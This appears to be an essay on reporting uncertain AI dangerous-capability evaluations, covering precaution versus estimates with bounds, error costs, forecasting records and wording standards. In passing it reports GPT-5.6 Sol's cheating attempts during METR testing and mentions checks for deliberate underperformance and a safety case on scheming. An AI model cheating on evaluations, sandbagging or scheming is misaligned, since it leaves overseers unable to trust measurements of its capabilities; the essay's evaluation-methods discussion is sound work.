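Defenders of the precautionary assumption argue that missing a dangerous capability can do far more harm than wrongly suspecting one. They also argue that a model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it is safe, and that developers should have to provide stronger evidence because they create the risk and know their models best.

People disagree most about who should bear the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of policy proposals, contrasts two views. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk sectors commonly do. Wasil and others have suggested evidence about a model's outputs, internal workings and training, but acknowledge that the research is at an early stage. A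 regulator who required such evidence now might find that no developer could supply it.

Righetti also argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Success is usually more informative than failure, but the reverse is true when the test is much easier than the dangerous activity. If a model fails a well-run exam on basic virology, it is unlikely to be able to guide anyone through the laboratory work. The argument offers little reassurance once models pass the easy exams, and the best models already outscore experts on some biology benchmarks.

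Vague thresholds strengthen the case for precaution. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that capability thresholds may be fairly abstract, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has definitively reached one. It also stresses that models should not accidentally reach a threshold before stronger safeguards are in place.

Too much precaution can also cause problems. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) warns that an overly strict evaluation can lead to needless limits on a model, and that people may then distrust the evaluation when a real risk emerges. Precautionary findings may also have to withstand a legal challenge. Apollo Research wrote in January 2024, in a passage Transformer quotes, that evaluations need to be especially trustworthy when a decision not to deploy a model would cost a company a lot of money and the company might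 fight it in court.

A more basic objection is that no amount of testing can fully satisfy the assumption. However many attempts fail, the true success rate could still be above zero, so an evaluator can say "we cannot rule it out" about every model. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, criticised the minimax rule, which has a similar weakness. People who follow it choose the option whose worst case is least bad, however unlikely that case is, as if nature were an intelligent opponent trying to hurt them. Jeffrey considered this an unprofitable extreme as a general policy. He admitted that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but said we lack an account of when.

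Evaluators can answer this objection by deciding in advance how unlikely a capability must be before they treat it as ruled out. Whether they should choose 1% or, say, 10% depends on how the harm from underestimating the capability compares with the harm from overestimating it.

### A best estimate with bounds

An evaluator who reports a best estimate with bounds leaves the decision-maker to weigh the harm of erring high against the harm of erring low. The argument for this is that errors would affect readers differently, that any single cautious figure hides information some of them need, and that whoever is responsible for the consequences should choose the safety margin. Standard risk management separates the tasks in the same way. Ziosi and colleagues write that risk analysis determines the likelihood and consequences of a risk, and a later stage decides whether the risk is acceptable.

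The decision-maker can then follow a simple rule. Suppose that underestimating a capability costs *c*ᵤ per unit of error and overestimating it costs *c*ₒ. Let *F* be the probability that the true value lies below the working figure. Raising the figure by one small unit saves *c*ᵤ with probability 1 − *F* and costs *c*ₒ with probability *F*. It is worth raising the figure until the two balance:

*c*ᵤ(1 − *F*) = *c*ₒ*F*, so *F* = *c*ᵤ/(*c*ᵤ + *c*ₒ)

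The best single figure is the quantile at that probability. For example, suppose a time horizon has a median of 12 hours and a 97.5th percentile of 60 hours, which is close to METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose also that it follows a lognormal distribution, so its logarithm follows a bell curve. The 97.5th percentile of a bell curve is 1.96 standard deviations above the median, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(60/12)/1.96, or about 0.82. If underestimating does nine times as much harm as overestimating by the same amount, the best figure is the 90th percentile. On the logarithmic scale, that is 1.28 standard deviations above the median, which gives 12 × exp(1.28 × 0.82) ≈ 34 hours.

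| Cost of underestimating : cost of overestimating | Best quantile | Working figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 9 | 10th percentile | 4.2 hours |
| 1 : 1 | 50th percentile | 12 hours |
| 9 : 1 | 90th percentile | 34 hours |
| 99 : 1 | 99th percentile | 81 hours |

A company that wants to give a model long jobs might use the first row, and an official worried about automated AI research might use one of the last two. Even that official should not automatically use the upper bound. At 9 to 1, using the upper bound of 60 hours gives an expected loss about a third higher than using 34 hours. Using the median of 12 hours gives an expected loss about 1.8 times as high as using 34.

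Reading a confidence interval as a probability distribution is a simplification. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated studies, but any particular interval doesn't necessarily have a 95% probability of containing it. METR's interval also leaves out some sources of error. The lognormal shape is only approximate, since it would put the lower end of the range at 2.4 hours, while METR's interval starts at 5.

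The rule also assumes that costs rise steadily with the size of the error, which they often don't. If a developer has to add safeguards at 40 hours, then mistaking 20 hours for 12 changes nothing. For a yes-or-no decision like this, acting is worthwhile when the chance of exceeding the threshold is greater than *c*ₒ/(*c*ᵤ + *c*ₒ). In the example, the chance that the horizon exceeds 40 hours is about 7%, so the safeguards are not worthwhile with costs of 9 to 1, where the cut-off is 10%, but are worthwhile with costs of 20 to 1, where it is just under 5%.

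This approach depends on the decision-maker using the range responsibly. A busy official may read only the central figure. The decision-maker is often the developer, which pays for unnecessary safeguards but suffers only part of the harm from a missed danger. This gives it an incentive to choose too small a margin. A regulator can limit this problem by setting the required probability before seeing the results.

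### How cautious steps compound

Adding the margin once, at the end, also prevents people from adding it several times by accident. An estimate of the harm from misuse might multiply four uncertain factors: how many people would attempt an attack, how many of them could get the materials, how much a model would help, and how much damage a successful attack would do. If a different team estimates each factor and every team reports its 95th percentile to be safe, the final estimate will include four margins.

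If the factors are independent and lognormal with the same spread, *σ*, then each team's figure is 1.645*σ* above the median on the logarithmic scale, and the logarithm of the product is 4 × 1.645*σ* above its median. Because independent errors partly cancel, the standard deviation of that logarithm is only 2*σ*. The logarithm is therefore 3.29 standard deviations above its median, which puts the product near its 99.95th percentile.

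Each team accepted a 1 in 20 chance that its figure was too low, but the chance that the final figure is too low is only about 1 in 2,000. By the quantile rule, a 1 in 20 chance is right if an underestimate is 19 times as bad as an overestimate of the same size, and a 1 in 2,000 chance is right if it is about 2,000 times as bad, a ratio that nobody chose. If each factor's 95th percentile is twice its median, multiplying the teams' figures gives 16 times the product's median, but the product's true 95th percentile is only four times its median. The teams would have reached that value by each reporting roughly the 79th percentile.

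The effect is smaller when the factors tend to rise and fall together, and it disappears if they are perfectly correlated. The effect also works in the other direction. An evaluator who uses a small computing budget, scores every doubtful run as a failure and then reports the lower end of the interval may publish a figure far below any reasonable lower bound.

### Can evaluators leave the costs of error to others?

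Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can avoid weighing the consequences of error themselves. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they cannot. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want much more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

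Jeffrey replied that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses. He imagined a physician deciding whether to vaccinate a child against polio and a veterinarian deciding whether to use the same batch of vaccine on a pet monkey. Both can use the same probability that the batch is safe and reach different decisions. No single verdict suits both, and applying the strictest standard to everyone would give the wrong answer for anyone with less at stake. Essentially the same argument supports reporting a best estimate with bounds.

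Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 7% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 7%, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses of that kind either, though he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, showed that the consequences of error also matter when scientists choose methods and classify data, before anyone calculates a probability. One of her examples is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of female rats' livers three times. At the middle dose, they counted 20 rats out of 50 with tumours in 1978, 27 in 1980 and 9 in 1990. The seven pathologists of 1990 disagreed so much that they decided by majority vote.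 Classifying every borderline growth as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous than classifying them all as harmless.

METR faced a similar choice about how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts. The model's estimated time horizon varied more than twentyfold depending on how they were scored. If METR had published only its standard estimate and interval, decision-makers could not have corrected for the scoring rule.

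*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that scientists can avoid such value judgements by stating their uncertainties explicitly and wording their findings carefully. METR did something like this when it published results under three scoring rules. Publishing alternative results works well for a few large choices, but an evaluator can't do it for every borderline score, prompt and budget. Jeffrey's approach therefore suits the final step of an evaluation, and Douglas is right that the earlier steps still involve judgements about which errors matter.

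If evaluators weigh the consequences of error, they might bend the evidence. In *The Myth of Objective Scientists*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Pielke objects that Douglas's reasoning would let scientists interpret evidence to support an action they already favour. An evaluator who wants AI development to slow down could, for example, score every doubtful run as a success. Douglas does not allow this, because she holds that the consequences of error can affect how much evidence a scientist requires but are not evidence for or against a hypothesis. *Inductive Risk* quotes a later statement of hers that scientists should weigh the consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly".

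Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether an evaluator has respected this distinction. They can tell more easily if the evaluator decides how to score doubtful cases before seeing any results and then reports how much the opposite rule would change the finding.

### Climate science and nuclear safety

Betz's model of careful reporting was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In the same year, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists tend to understate future climate change. They compared earlier projections with later observations and found that scientists, particularly in IPCC assessments, had underpredicted at least some of the main effects of warming. They attributed this to professional norms of restraint, which lead scientists to demand more evidence for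 alarming conclusions than for mild ones.

An estimate can be too low even when every statement in it is accurate. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, and stated that this range left out rapid future changes in ice flow, which scientists could not yet model well. A reader who remembers only the range will expect too small a rise. A capability estimate can mislead in the same way if its error range covers the choice of tasks but leaves out the possibility of better elicitation.

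US nuclear regulators started with the opposite tendency, and from 1974 their rules required pessimistic assumptions when analysts modeled accidents in which a reactor loses its coolant. Analysts had to assume, for example, that the fuel would give off 20% more heat after shutdown than the standard estimate. After years of experiments, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed the rules in 1988 to allow realistic models as well. Analysts who used them had to quantify the uncertainty and show a high probability that the reactor would stay within its safety limits.

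One common method is to run the model 59 times with randomly drawn inputs and take the highest temperature. This temperature has about a 95% chance of being above the 95th percentile, by the same arithmetic as for 59 straight failures on a test. The limits remained strict, and with the realistic models, regulators put much of the caution into the required probability, where anyone could see how large it was.

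AI evaluators could copy this arrangement, but they know less about what they are modelling. Nuclear engineers had large experiments to check their models against and reasonable ranges for most inputs. Nobody has comparable data on, say, how much a hostile state could improve a stolen model by training it further. An openly pessimistic assumption about an unknown like that is better than a precise range that leaves it out.

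### False alarms, false reassurance and publicity

Each kind of error also affects how people receive later findings. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics have often cited the episode as a reason to discount later warnings. But a nine-month delay was a fairly minor drawback, so the decision could have been reasonable even if the chance of serious misuse was low.

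A good warning policy can produce many false alarms. Suppose evaluators issue a warning whenever the chance of a dangerous capability is above 5%, and most warnings concern models just above that level. Nearly 19 out of 20 warnings will be false alarms, even if the evaluators' probabilities are accurate. Readers who don't know the rule may conclude that the evaluators are incompetent and ignore a later warning that is correct.

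False reassurance is harder to notice than a false alarm, because nobody complains until something goes wrong. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower range, but a newer version soon completed it, so anyone reassured by the failure would have had little time to adjust.

A probability also lets decision-makers match the response to the risk. If unnecessary extra testing would do a hundredth as much harm as missing the capability, testing is worthwhile when the chance that the capability exists is at least about 1%. If halting development unnecessarily would do half as much harm as missing the capability, halting is worthwhile only when that chance is at least about 33%. An evaluator who reports only "ruled out" or "not ruled out" does not help decision-makers choose between those responses.

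A developer can also use a high estimate for marketing, because describing a model as dangerously capable tells customers and investors that it is powerful. A developer that wants to avoid the cost of safeguards has the opposite incentive. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, many respondents expected that incentive to make companies reluctant to report high scores on a hacking benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* suggests that the respondents overestimated this reluctance. That is only weak evidence of a marketing motive, since a company might also publish high scores to be open about the danger.

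An evaluator who always chooses the higher estimate may help the developer advertise its model, and one who always chooses the lower estimate may help it avoid safeguards. The evaluator can guard against both by requiring equally good evidence for a developer's claims that its model is powerful and its claims that the model is safe.

### Which way past errors ran

Evaluators could correct for a bias if past estimates had mostly been wrong in one direction. The best record comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants, some of them subject experts and others superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the results for the 38 of 172 questions settled so far.

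The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI. Language models did much better than expected on three benchmarks, and in July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given the Olympiad result a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across all four outcomes, the experts' average probability was 24.6% and the superforecasters' was 9.7%. All four outcomes reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress, so they are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than four independent surprises would be.

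The participants did not underestimate technology in general. The experts' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 60 times the actual figure, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. Across all the settled questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

Later forecasts of AI benchmark scores were also too low. In late 2025, the median expert on a panel run by the same institute expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out in a comment that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had already solved three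 between them.

People who expected rapid progress made more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI analysed a 2025 survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
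| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high partly because of faults in the benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit that found flawed tests in at least 59% of the 138 problems it examined. Those flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole set.

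The underestimate most relevant to evaluators was on hacking. The respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI treats this as another underestimate of what models could do. But a developer can raise a rating simply because it could not rule the capability out, and the uplift trial with novices found no clear benefit.

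Forecasts of practical usefulness have sometimes been too high, as they were before METR's 2025 trial with software developers.

Erring high on every estimate would reduce the error in forecasts of test scores, but it could make this second kind of error worse. An evaluator can correct for each separately by forecasting scores from recent trends, which are a better guide than expert opinion has been, and then applying a stated discount for the difference between test tasks and real work.

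## How to word an uncertain finding

Many readers will see only one sentence or one score from an evaluation, and a score on its own can mislead them. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the earlier o1 had both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory procedures, so o3 appeared no better at virology than o1. But OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer to each question. SecureBio later recommended a harder version of its test, in which a model has to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% on it while o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the models may have reached the ceiling of the easier version.

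### What readers need to know

To judge a claim about capability, readers need to know the scoring rule, the exact version of the system, how the evaluators elicited its performance, and what budget they allowed. The version matters because a later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed a cyber range that an earlier one had failed. The budget matters because a larger token budget alone raised AISI's estimate of one model's time horizon about sixfold. Someone who saw both estimates without the budgets would think one was a mistake.

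Readers also need a comparison group. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six chemistry and biology tests with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see only that the new model was somewhat better. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, they found that Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

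Every score also needs a range. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a July 2026 post by Canada's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval is 74% to 89%, which is where the score might fall on a different set of similar questions, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

The last two items connect the score to a conclusion. Evaluators should state which score (the threshold) would count as strong evidence for or against the capability, and what result would have changed their minds. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which the evaluators decide in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that a model cannot troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert. A higher score would be only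 minor evidence that it can, and would lead to more testing, because multiple-choice questions are much easier than real laboratory work. If evaluators choose the threshold after they see the score, they can make almost any result look reassuring.

STREAM is a reporting standard with 28 criteria, which its developers wrote after consulting 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its guidance, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. The table compares both with the Canadian post.

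| What evaluators should state | McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | International Network | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| System version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elicitation | Yes, in detail for full credit | Yes, including settings tried and dropped | Prompts and settings |
| Budget | Time or token limits, for full credit | Reasoning effort | Not specifically |
| Comparison group | Human baseline, or a reason for leaving it out | Recommended where useful | Other models |
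| Scoring rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold | Yes | Outside its scope | No |
| Result that would have changed the conclusion | Yes | Outside its scope | No |

The three agree on how to describe a test but differ on what to conclude from it. The International Network explicitly leaves out the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow all its advice and publish a well-documented number without saying what it means. The French institute comes closest to covering interpretation. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the institute recommends that evaluators first work out which results would change the next step. It offers this as a way to choose tests when money is short, but saying which results those are would be just as useful in the published report.

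There is least guidance for the capabilities that are hardest to measure. The International Network's guidance covers automated tests of models but not tests of agents, uplift trials, expert assessment or open-world evaluations, which evaluators increasingly need as automated tests saturate. The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks in chemistry and biology, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend. STREAM also measures only how well a developer reports a test, so a developer could get full marks for clearly reporting a bad test.

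STREAM has some useful requirements beyond the eight in the table. Developers should predict how much the model might improve over the next three to six months with better elicitation, say how long their safety team had to consider the results before release, and describe any notable disagreement about what the results mean. Developers may leave out dangerous details if they show those details to an independent body and publish its confirmation.

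### Whether developers connect results to conclusions

Critics complained in 2025 that developers published strong scores and then declared their models safe without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion. OpenAI, for example, wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. o3 scored close to the maximum on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI did not explain why those results put the model below its threshold, or what result would have put it above. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it called one set of biology tests too saturated to rule anything out. It used the same tests for Claude 4 without repeating the warning.

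Reed and colleagues graded the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025, against the 23 STREAM criteria that applied. For 16 of the criteria, at least one report met the minimum for at least one test. No report met the other seven, and no developer specified concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. The reports had wide gaps even in basic description. On each company's best-documented test, Google DeepMind at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, OpenAI 11 of 20 and Anthropic 11 of 23. All three graders had helped write STREAM, and the reports came out before it existed. The graders did send their grades to the companies for comment.

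The 2026 evidence consists of individual cases, so it suggests that the complaint still holds but can't show how common the problem is. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns Google DeepMind's long argument that its models could not scheme effectively. The outside reviewers read the argument, the company's safety policy and the model's documentation, but could not tell whether the argument had influenced the decision to release Gemini 2.5 or was only research. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that companies often fail to say whether a threshold concerns a model used by a novice or an expert. It adds that many companies compare a new model mainly with existing ones. That comparison won't reveal a danger that builds up through small increases from one model to the next.

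When a threshold is explicit, readers can work out for themselves whether a measurement error could change the conclusion. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a threshold for automated AI research, which a model crosses if scores on a composite index rise at five times a baseline rate. To apply it to Claude Mythos Preview, the researchers had to extract the scores from the PDF of Anthropic's report, and they warned that the figures were imprecise. They got rates of 2.7 and 3.3 times the baseline, depending on which earlier model they used for comparison. The higher rate came from a gain of 9 points in 61 days. The model would have needed to gain about 14 points to cross the threshold, so a small error in reading the scores would not have changed the result.

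Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was better in this respect, because its threshold and its estimate of Anthropic's own speed-up were specific enough for METR to compare the two and disagree.

### Four forms of finding

Evaluators usually state a conclusion about a capability in one of four forms: "we found no evidence", "we found evidence against", "we could not test", or "the capability is at least this high". Suppose the question is whether Larch, an invented model, can take control of a defended company network without human help. The table gives a possible wording for each form and the evidence that would justify it.

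| Form | Wording | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | "Larch failed all 30 attempts on one defended network, with 50 million tokens per attempt. It was still making progress when its budget ran out, so we cannot rule out success with more." | A record of how hard the evaluators looked |
| Evidence against | "Larch failed all 60 attempts on our easiest defended network, with three different scaffolds. It never got past the second of 20 steps, and a larger budget did not help. Junior security testers usually finish. We put the chance that criminals could use Larch to take over a defended network this year below 5%." | A test that a capable system would probably pass, strong elicitation, and checks for deliberate underperformance |
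| Could not test | "We have no simulated network with active defenders. Our results on undefended networks do not settle the question." | The reason, and what would make a test possible |
| At least this high | "Larch took control of a defended network in 2 of 30 attempts, without human help. A better set-up might succeed more often." | Full records of the successes, checked for cheating, leaked answers and outside help |

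Readers most often confuse the first form with the second. "We found no evidence" is true even if the evaluators made one half-hearted attempt, and after 30 straight failures the model's chance of success could still be as high as 9.5% per attempt. A failure counts as evidence against a capability only if a model with the capability would probably have passed. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that Larch has the capability, and that a model without it always fails the test. If a capable model would pass 90% of the time, a failure lowers the 30% to about 4%. If a capable model would pass only 20% of the time, perhaps because the scaffold is poor, a failure lowers it only to about 26%. The score is the same in both cases, so evaluators have to explain why they think the test would have detected the capability.

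Evaluators who prefer evidential caution will favour "we found no evidence", and those who prefer the precautionary assumption will favour "we cannot rule it out". Either phrase is misleading on its own, so the wording in the first row reports the failures and says that success remains possible.

"We could not test" is the easiest statement to leave out, because evaluators dislike reporting gaps. It also gives readers the clearest idea of what to do next, such as paying for a harder test, asking the developer for a version of the model without refusals, or delaying a decision. An evaluator who reports only the tests that worked leaves readers to assume that those tests covered everything important.

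*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes rules for published safety claims. Under these rules, a claim that a model has not reached a threshold, or lacks a worrying capability, needs its own supporting material. A benchmark score alone is exempt until somebody uses it to draw a conclusion about safety. This seems the right place to set the requirement, because most errors in this area come from the step between the score and the conclusion.

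### METR's headline for the developer trial

Even a carefully worded finding must still be accurate when it is shortened. METR faced this problem in 2025 when it announced its trial with open-source developers, who took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them faster. METR later described how it chose the main chart's title.

METR considered using the paper's title, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, on the chart, but rejected it because it doesn't give the result. METR expected the chart to spread widely without the paper, and thought readers would make up their own takeaway if the chart didn't include one.

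Another candidate title was "Developers Overestimate Speedup". METR had good reasons to prefer it. The evidence for the overestimate was stronger than the evidence for the slowdown, because one end of the interval for the slowdown was close to zero, but the whole interval was far from what the developers had predicted. METR also thought the overestimate was more likely to hold for other people and other tools.

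METR chose to state the slowdown in the title anyway. It was confident that the effect was real for this group of developers, and thought a title mentioning only the overestimates would not convey it adequately. It also had reason to guard against its own views, since many of its researchers believed that AI was advancing quickly and its recent work on time horizons pointed the same way. If they were wrong, playing down the slowdown would have led the public into the same mistake. METR then added as much context as it could to the title and subtitle, including the developers' experience, the size and complexity of their projects, and the number of people and tasks.

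METR describes two extremes for reporting an uncertain finding. An evaluator can publish the takeaway it believes is correct, which works only if its general view of AI is also correct. Or it can publish the data and let readers draw their own conclusions, which avoids imposing a view but leaves people who are in a hurry or new to the subject to misread the result. If the evaluator doesn't summarise the finding, others who know less will. METR's rule is to give the most accurate description it can at every length, from one sentence to the full paper.

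An earlier misreading of its time-horizon paper had influenced METR. Many readers took the paper to be about all tasks, although METR meant only software tasks that a computer can score. The paper discussed this limit at length, but METR wished it had been clearer in some places, such as the blog post, which many people read instead.

The title has remained fairly accurate. METR's second trial suggested, though not reliably, that some of the same developers had begun to work faster with AI. If so, "AI slows down developers" became false within a year, but it is still true that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed down the 16 developers in the first trial.

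METR's rule doesn't cover which qualification to keep when there is room for only one. AISI states one of its results in full. It estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task in AISI's set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes and resemble those in AISI's suite. Few newspapers would print all of these qualifications. A sensible approach is to keep the one whose omission would most change the reader's decision. For a security official, this is probably the token limit, because an attacker can buy more tokens.

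### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation had to summarise two very different results for one model on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The benchmark consists of simple turn-based games in which players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one piece of test software, or harness, and 99.9% with another.

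The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long conversations. The choice of harness affected scores more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

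ARC Prize published both scores, explained that they measure different things, and said it would label and report both in future. An average would not have been useful, because readers need the two scores for different purposes. The 62.7% is the fair figure for comparing companies. The 99.9% is closer to what a customer could achieve with OpenAI's own features. It is also the better starting point for assessing dangerous capabilities, since an attacker would use whichever software worked best.

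News coverage soon left out the labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness, and admits that TNW did the same. This comparison makes the new score look nearly 13 times as high as the old one, but in the Standard harness it was about 8 times as high. The gap may be smaller still when both models use OpenAI's features. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect of similar features on GPT-5.6 Sol. Tripling 7.8% gives about 23%, though OpenAI may have used a different set of games.

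ARC Prize was less careful with another result. Its summary says that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, but mentions only further down that this was in the Provider Adapter harness. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes a member of ARC Prize on the same 96%, and the quotation doesn't name the harness either. Evaluators have to state the test conditions in the same sentence as the result, because people will copy that sentence. The headline of Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, includes both results and the reason for the difference.

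When it reported the result, ARC Prize also wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). This was more convincing because ARC Prize had said when it launched the benchmark, before any model came close to a perfect score, that such a score would not prove AGI.

### "Too early to tell"

In May 2026, AISI had a clear result but did not know what it meant for the future. In November 2025, it had estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI wrote that it was "too early to tell" whether they marked a new pace.

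AISI put firm statements around the phrase, which can otherwise be a way to avoid a conclusion. It said that capability was growing fast and doubling in a matter of months, whichever models and methods it used. The 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any one earlier model. AISI also listed what the evidence could not show, including when AI would reach any particular threshold and how models would do against defended systems. CyberScoop, a security news site, included the uncertainty in its report, which suggests that journalists will repeat a qualification if it is short and close to the main result.

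AISI could have said what evidence would settle the question. If the two models were a one-off jump, later models should improve at the old rate from a higher starting point. If the pace had changed, later models should rise further and further above the old trend. With a new doubling time of 3 months, for example, horizons would grow by a factor of 4 in six months, compared with 2.4 at the old rate. The two explanations would then differ by a factor of only about 1.7, rising to about 2.7 after a year. The error ranges for the strongest models are so wide that "too early" could easily mean a year.

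Waiting would also solve only part of the problem. AISI's suite had just six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them on every attempt, even with the token limit. Results from more models would show whether the jump was isolated, but not how far the models had gone beyond the longest tasks. For that question, "we could not test" is more accurate than "too early to tell", because answering it requires harder tests. AISI did say that its newest results were at the limit of what the suite could measure, and that it was building harder tests.

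### Words for probabilities

Evaluators also use words such as "unlikely" and "plausible" without saying what probability they mean. In November 2026, METR wrote that Anthropic's models had "plausibly" crossed the company's threshold for automated research. One reader might take this as a 20% chance and another as 60%, and the two readers could reasonably want different safeguards.

In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-led attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, then deputy head of the office that produced it, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent argued for fixed definitions of such phrases, and both US intelligence agencies and the IPCC now have them.

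| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

Fixed definitions help report writers agree with each other, but they help readers much less. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu et al., 2014) tested the IPCC's phrases on people in 24 countries. Readers took the phrases as less extreme than the IPCC meant, reading "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely, even when they could consult the definitions. They did better when the sentence itself gave the numbers next to the phrase.

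Neither scale suits dangerous capabilities very well, because the important differences are often between small probabilities. If extra testing is worthwhile above a 1% chance and a halt above 33%, the IPCC's "unlikely" covers both risks that need no extra testing and risks that need a great deal of it. The US scale has no phrase for a chance below 1%. Evaluators should therefore give a number or a range, and add a phrase only to help people who find numbers difficult.

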